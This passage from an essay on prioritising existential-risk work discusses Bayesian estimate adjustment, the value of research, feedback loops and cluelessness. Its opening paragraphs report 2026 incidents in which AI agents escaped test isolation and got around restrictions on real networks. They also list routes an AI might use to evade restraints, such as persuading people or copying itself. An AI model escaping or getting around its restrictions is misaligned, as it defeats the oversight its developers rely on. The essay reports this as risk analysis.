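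It is much harder to judge how close any of this came to a catastrophe. Reactor engineers can use equipment records to score a near miss, but nobody has such records for the steps between an AI agent escaping and a disaster that kills millions. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. The attack is therefore weak evidence that AI systems would try to seize power, though an agent could do great harm while pursuing a trivial aim.

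The incidents should still change some people's estimates. Suppose that someone who expects a catastrophe would have given a 90 percent chance of such incidents by 2026, and someone who does not would have given 45 percent. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an observer who had thought there was a 9 percent chance that the first person was right should raise that to about 17 percent. If both people had given the incidents the same chance, the observer's estimate should not change.

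The number of incidents, like the number of false nuclear alarms, would be a poor target. A company could reduce it just by running fewer tests. For the number to be useful, companies would also have to report how many tests they ran and how well they isolated the agents, as reactor operators report both failures and years of operation.

### Is the danger invisible to science?

Even good measurements of today's models might reveal little about extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider an extreme version of Goodhart's law, in which almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it with unlimited power. They ask what a scientific model would need to include before anyone could use it to test the argument, but take no position on whether the claim is true.

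They explain the idea with a rocket. If someone claims that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still cannot test the claim. A model for the argument about AI would similarly need these features:

- Things that people value, such as happiness or staying alive, have to emerge from simpler parts. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons labelled "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying what people want.
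- The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Human extinction is a possible result.
- The AI has some way around restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, breaking the restraints or doing something its designers did not foresee.

A mathematical model simple enough to solve will probably leave out the danger, while one that includes everything may be too complex to solve. Experiments might require researchers to build increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the risk if it is real. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that scientists might be unable to determine with current methods whether AI could cause extinction.

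This is a good reason not to feel reassured by simple models in which nothing goes wrong, but it is less convincing as a claim that people cannot gather useful evidence. Kovarik and colleagues accept that researchers might learn something by dividing the question into smaller ones, and that a system too complex for proofs can still be suitable for experiments. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents got around restrictions on real computer networks, which is already evidence on one part of the argument.

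*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends this kind of work. Researchers could study, for example, how giving a system more access changes the consequences of its mistakes, or how well an organisation's safeguards work under pressure. But the paper acknowledges that any final estimate of the risk of extinction would still depend on assumptions about the future and about steps that nobody has observed.

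The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the answers to the smaller questions can be combined. Researchers can't just multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, because a system clever enough to defeat one may be clever enough to defeat the rest. They could test all the safeguards together against one system, but would have to repeat the test whenever a more capable system appeared.

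## What should be done when no proxy can be trusted?

For some dangers, nobody has found a measure that clearly tracks the risk, but people still have to decide where to put their money and effort. Some people turn to other problems, where they can see results. Others rely on argument, fund research, check the early steps of a plan, or back many plans at once.

### Working where results show

Kaufman took the first course in 2015, when he ranked bed nets above AI safety. Holden Karnofsky had already made a statistical argument for that course in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply a string of guesses, get an enormous expected benefit and act on it.

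His argument starts from online ratings. The website BeerAdvocate added ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because more evidence supports its rating.

Charities have no such count of reviews, so Karnofsky proposed a formula that uses the likely size of the error instead. Let m be the value of an average project and s the typical spread around it, which together make up the prior, or starting belief. Let e be the estimate for a particular project and d its typical error. If the spread and the error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best guess is:

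(m/s² + e/d²) / (1/s² + 1/d²)

With an average of 1 and a spread of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Estimated value | Typical error | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

A donor should therefore prefer the project with an estimate of 5 to the one with an estimate of 100. Independent arguments for the larger figure could reverse that preference. If four independent estimates of 100 each have a typical error of 10, their average has a typical error of 5, and the best guess for that project rises from 2 to 4.8. But four estimates that share a mistaken assumption are little more reliable than one.

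The adjustment matters most to someone who compares many projects, because the highest estimate is usually one of the luckiest, a problem called the optimizer's curse. If 100 projects were all worth 1 and each estimate had a typical error of 10, the best-looking project would look worth about 26. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) warns that the Bayesian correction suits cases with plenty of past data on estimates and results. Donors to work on preventing extinction don't have that data.

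They also have to guess how widely charities vary in cost-effectiveness. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, started from a rough estimate that charities treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis could save a life for $100, and assumed that this put them among the best 5 percent. If most charities fell within a 10,000-fold range, a typical one would need about $4,500 to save a life. If they fell within a tenfold range, it would need about $260.

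The shape of the prior matters even more. A normal prior has thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. With an average of 1 and a spread of 1, a project's chance of being worth more than 10 is below one in a billion billion. *Model Stability in Intervention Assessment* objects that such a prior rules out very large benefits before anyone has looked for them. Health programmes already seem to differ in cost-effectiveness by as much as 10,000 to 1. The essay also points out that in Karnofsky's main example, larger claims shrink more only because he made the error as large as the estimate, as in the last row of the table.

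To see what fatter tails do, suppose that 1 project in 1,000 is worth 100 and the rest are worth about 1. Analysts give an estimate of 100 to nine in ten of the exceptional projects, but also, by mistake, to 1 in 100 of the ordinary ones. Among 100,000 projects:

1. There are 100 exceptional projects, and analysts recognise 90 of them.
2. There are 99,900 ordinary projects, and analysts overrate 999 of them.
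3. A project with an estimate of 100 therefore has a 90 in 1,089 chance of being exceptional, or about 8 percent, and is worth about 9 on average.

That beats the modest project's value of 3. But if analysts overrate 1 in 10 ordinary projects, the average falls to 1.9 and the modest project is the better choice again. The choice depends on how common exceptional projects are and how often analysts overrate ordinary ones, and nobody has the past results needed to measure either for work to prevent extinction.

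Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, argued that very uncertain estimates deserve little weight even when the tails are fat. He used medians because the means came out unrealistically high, and he said that the same points applied to means but did not work this out. A donor who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean, which can be much higher than the median. In the example where analysts overrate 1 in 100 ordinary projects, projects with an estimate of 100 have a median value of about 1 and a mean value of about 9.

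Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to distrust a single large number. It doesn't show that work with visible results is always better.

### Trusting the argument

The 2016 reply to Kaufman, *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*, argues that people can have good reason to be confident in an action without observing its consequences. In its thought experiment, a government keeps donors underground and lets them give money but never lets them learn what their money did. They would still choose the charity they thought best.

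They probably would, but their reasons would come from years of seeing what worked above ground. A donor can do without feedback on one gift if other people have had feedback on similar gifts. The decision is harder when nobody has had any feedback on the subject. Another argument in the reply is that the founders of the Against Malaria Foundation took a similar risk, because they chose bed nets before seeing them work. That comparison is weak because researchers had tested treated nets in large randomised trials in the 1990s.

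In the reply's main analogy, a driver on a remote road passes a man with a flat tyre, which she knows how to change, and then sees someone lying motionless farther on. She has no medical training and no phone signal. Surely she should go to the person on the ground, because a life matters so much more than a tyre.

Most people would agree, but the driver has advantages that someone working on extinction lacks. She can walk over and see whether the person is breathing, and she can change the tyre afterwards, whereas a donor can't spend the same money twice. The analogy also leaves out the chance of doing harm. She might have a 3 percent chance of saving the person and a 1 percent chance of killing someone who would have recovered. If saving the life is worth as much as changing 1,000 tyres, trying is worth as much as changing 20. If both chances are 2 percent, trying is worth nothing. A closer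 comparison would be posting pills to a stranger with an unknown illness and never hearing back.

Someone who cannot identify the best plan may still be able to rule out many bad ones by reasoning. The reply notes that the driver should not start a religion that prophesies the person's recovery, or set the person on fire.

### Paying for knowledge first

The reply ends by recommending research into how to reduce existential risk over both bed nets and any particular project. By 2022 Kaufman had come to a similar view. In his talk, he had divided charitable work into exploring what to do and doing it, and had treated the lack of knowledge about existential risk as a reason to look elsewhere. He now thought that learning more about existential risk had been a strong candidate for the exploring.

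Other people had since done much of that research. In biosecurity, for instance, they had drawn up lists of specific projects. His complaint about AI had been mainly about one institute's work on theorems, and a year after the talk other researchers published an influential list of problems that people could study by experiment. He had also become less confident that governments were dealing with the better-understood risks, partly because of their response to the pandemic.

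He thought someone choosing a career would probably do more good by working on existential risk, depending on what suited them. But he did not conclude that donors should move their money from poverty to existential risk. The solid projects he knew of were short of people, not funds.

The value of research can be worked out in a simple case. A funder has $10 million. Bed nets do 5 units of good per million dollars. A speculative project has a 10 percent chance of doing 30 units per million and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 3. Without more information the funder should buy nets, for 50 units. If a $1 million study would show for certain whether the project works, the other $9 million would do, on average:

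(0.9 × 9 × 5) + (0.1 × 9 × 30) = 67.5 units

The study is worth paying for even though the funder will probably still buy nets afterward. But if a favorable result would raise the project's chance of success only from 10 to 12 percent, the project would average 3.6 units per million. The funder would then buy nets whatever the study found, and would have $1 million less to spend on them.

Research on extinction is often closer to the second study, since it rarely settles whether a project would work. People can also keep studying a problem long after they should have started trying to solve it. Kaufman was still convinced by the arguments against putting too much into exploration.

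### Checking the steps

Kaufman later went to work on detecting pandemics early. In an online discussion about how to compare charities that work on the long-term future, a commenter suggested that such work had no feedback at all. Kaufman replied that nobody can observe an extinction that a project averted, but that the project's earlier steps can provide feedback. His team looks for viruses by sequencing genetic material, and it can test how much of a virus shows up in the data when a given share of people are infected. It can also withhold what it knows about a familiar virus and see whether its methods still find the virus, which is a fair test of how they would handle a new one.

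The commenter accepted that these tests give clear answers but pointed out that many uncertain steps separate them from the goal. The next catastrophic pandemic might not come from a known virus, slightly better detection might not be what catches it, and early warning might not help much.

Suppose the team doubles the chance of early detection from 20 to 40 percent, and can prove it. The benefit still depends on what governments do with the warning:

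| If early warning cuts the chance of catastrophe by | Fall in the overall risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because governments ignore it | 0% |
| A tenth | 2% |
| A half | 11% |

The tests can therefore show which of two detection methods is better, but not whether detection is a better use of money than stockpiling masks. A team could pass every test and still be failing without anyone knowing. This matters less if others study the steps after detection, as researchers do when they time how fast countries respond to real outbreaks.

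*Feedback from where?* complains more broadly about charities run by effective altruists. It lists several that focus on numbers such as pledges signed or advice calls made, and claims that these feedback loops don't connect back to reality. Staff at some of the charities disagreed. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, said that the charity used calls only as an early indicator and had checked that they correlated with changes in people's careers. He said it also interviewed the people whose changes seemed most important and estimated their impact. He estimated that this evaluation took 5 to 10 percent of staff time.

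Using an easy-to-collect measure this way is sensible because someone checks it against a better one. But the better measure here still includes a judgment about whether a given career makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Spreading the bets

*Playing in the dark*, an essay about efforts to make AI go well, is more pessimistic about interim results. It compares these efforts to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5 percent of the money wagered. Luck hides an edge that small until the two players have played roughly 100,000 hands, and humanity will live through the arrival of powerful AI only once, so people should not infer much from apparent success or failure.

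The essay's historical example is the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, brought in talented young analysts, who tracked what they could count, such as casualties, flights and the ratio of enemy to friendly deaths. The figures improved, but the United States lost the war. The essay suggests that AI benchmarks could mislead people in the same way.

Vietnam is good evidence that people can overlook a better question when they have a flattering number, but weaker evidence that nobody could have known better. In 1967 analysts in McNamara's own department pointed out that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore limit its own losses, so trying to wear it down was unlikely to work. They also relied on data, which they used to work out how the war would have to be won.

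The essay recommends investing as venture capitalists do. They back many young companies, expect most to fail, and wait about ten years without moving money in response to every piece of news. Some of the money should go to ideas that most experts find unpromising.

Funding several projects raises the chance of at least one success more when the projects rest on different assumptions. Ten independent projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success, have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. If all ten instead depend on the same theory, which has an even chance of being right, and each has a 20 percent chance of success if it is, then each project still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45 percent. Funders who want variety therefore have to look at the assumptions behind projects, since ten organisations may share one view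 of the danger.

The comparison with investors fails in two ways. Venture capitalists eventually find out which companies made money and use this to choose better, while people who prevent an extinction may never learn which project did it. Investors also can't lose more than they put in, but a project on dangerous viruses could start the pandemic it was meant to prevent, and no success elsewhere in the portfolio would make up for that. Strange ideas may deserve some money, but only after someone has checked how much harm they could do.

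### Choosing aims that help in many ways

Another way to cope with uncertainty is to pursue aims that would help against many dangers. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher concerned with reducing suffering, argues for using proxies to guide work on preventing futures with far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. Others with the same concern call this a "proxy focus". They start with factors that raise the risk, as doctors do with smoking or high blood pressure, and look for their opposites. They suggest aims such as more cooperation between rival groups, better safeguards against cruel leaders, and AI systems that fail safely.

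Part of the case for these aims is that people find it hard to stay motivated by a goal that is abstract, endless and only faintly under their control, while a more concrete aim is easier to work on and to share with others. That is probably true, but it brings back the worry about drift, because an aim can become popular for being pleasant to work on, regardless of its effect on the risk. "More cooperation" is also hard to measure, and it isn't always good, since the members of a cruel regime may cooperate very well.

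Vinding also favours keeping many risk factors within safe bounds instead of trying to eliminate one. People who take this approach expect the factors to make each other worse, but that alone doesn't justify spreading the effort. If three factors of 2 multiply together, the total is 8. Cutting one of them to 1 halves the total to 4, but sharing the same reduction equally among all three leaves it at about 4.6. Spreading the effort is better if each factor gets harder to reduce as it gets smaller, or if disaster requires several of them to be high at once. Either could well be true, but would need to be shown.

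### When the direction is unknown

All these answers assume that people can at least tell whether an action is more likely to help than to harm. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines cases where they may be unable to.

Some of the uncertainty is harmless. Helping an old woman across the road delays her and everyone she meets, which changes who is conceived that day and so all later history. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but not helping her is just as likely to. The actual effects will almost certainly not balance out, but the two possibilities cancel when we calculate the expected effects, as they did for the dropped pencil in the collider debate.

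Greaves thinks other cases are harder because people have particular reasons to expect good long-term effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is bed nets. Saving a child's life affects the size of the population for decades, and informed people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These indirect effects could be larger than the benefit to the child.

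This is a serious problem for anyone who prefers bed nets for their visible results. Researchers can count malaria cases, but they have not measured the effects that Greaves describes. The nets still have one clear, measured benefit, unlike most work on preventing extinction.

One answer is to settle on a single probability. If a donor thinks a policy has a 55 percent chance of lowering a risk by one unit and a 45 percent chance of raising it by one unit, the expected gain is 0.1 units, and the donor should support the policy. Greaves takes this answer seriously but also considers that the evidence may justify only a range of probabilities. If any probability of success from 30 to 70 percent is reasonable, the expected effect ranges from 0.4 units of harm to 0.4 units of benefit. Under one rule she considers, the donor may then either support or reject the policy. Under another, there is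 no fact about which choice is permissible, and she thinks this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

She also points out that people face the same kind of problem when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and few are paralysed by it. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who dislikes a new job will soon notice and can leave. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between the easy and the hard cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

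People can look for actions that help under each of the main theories. One example is the separate testing facility that the American military built after the false alarm of 1979. More accurate missiles don't qualify because they don't help under every theory. This approach leaves out actions that would do a lot of good if one theory is right, and it can't guarantee protection if the correct theory is one that nobody has thought of.

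### Matching the answer to the risk

The right answer depends on which of the four properties a risk has:

| Property | What fits best | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Feedback from many similar cases and near misses | There is only one case |
| Distant in time | Research now, and checks on early steps | Conditions change before the harm arrives |
| Unprecedented | Research into how the disaster would happen, and bets that rest on different theories | All the theories share a mistake |
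| Fatal to everyone | Argument, with harmless tests of parts of the path | A vital step is too dangerous to test |

Karnofsky's formula works best for risks that are rare but not unprecedented, because people can learn from similar projects how much good to expect and how far off estimates tend to be. For an unprecedented risk, they have to base the prior on projects that may have little in common with the one in question.

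A large asteroid could kill everyone, but argument is enough to settle most decisions about that risk, because astronomers can calculate orbits and have already pushed one asteroid. Nuclear war has some precedent, and there have been many near misses, but people disagree about which policies make it less likely. It is safest to start with actions that both sides consider helpful.

An extinction caused by a new technology is harder to manage, because it would be unprecedented and final. If it is distant, funders have time for ten years of research before they choose a plan. If it might happen within five years, they have to act on the arguments they have, and should favour plans whose early steps can be tested in the next year or two.
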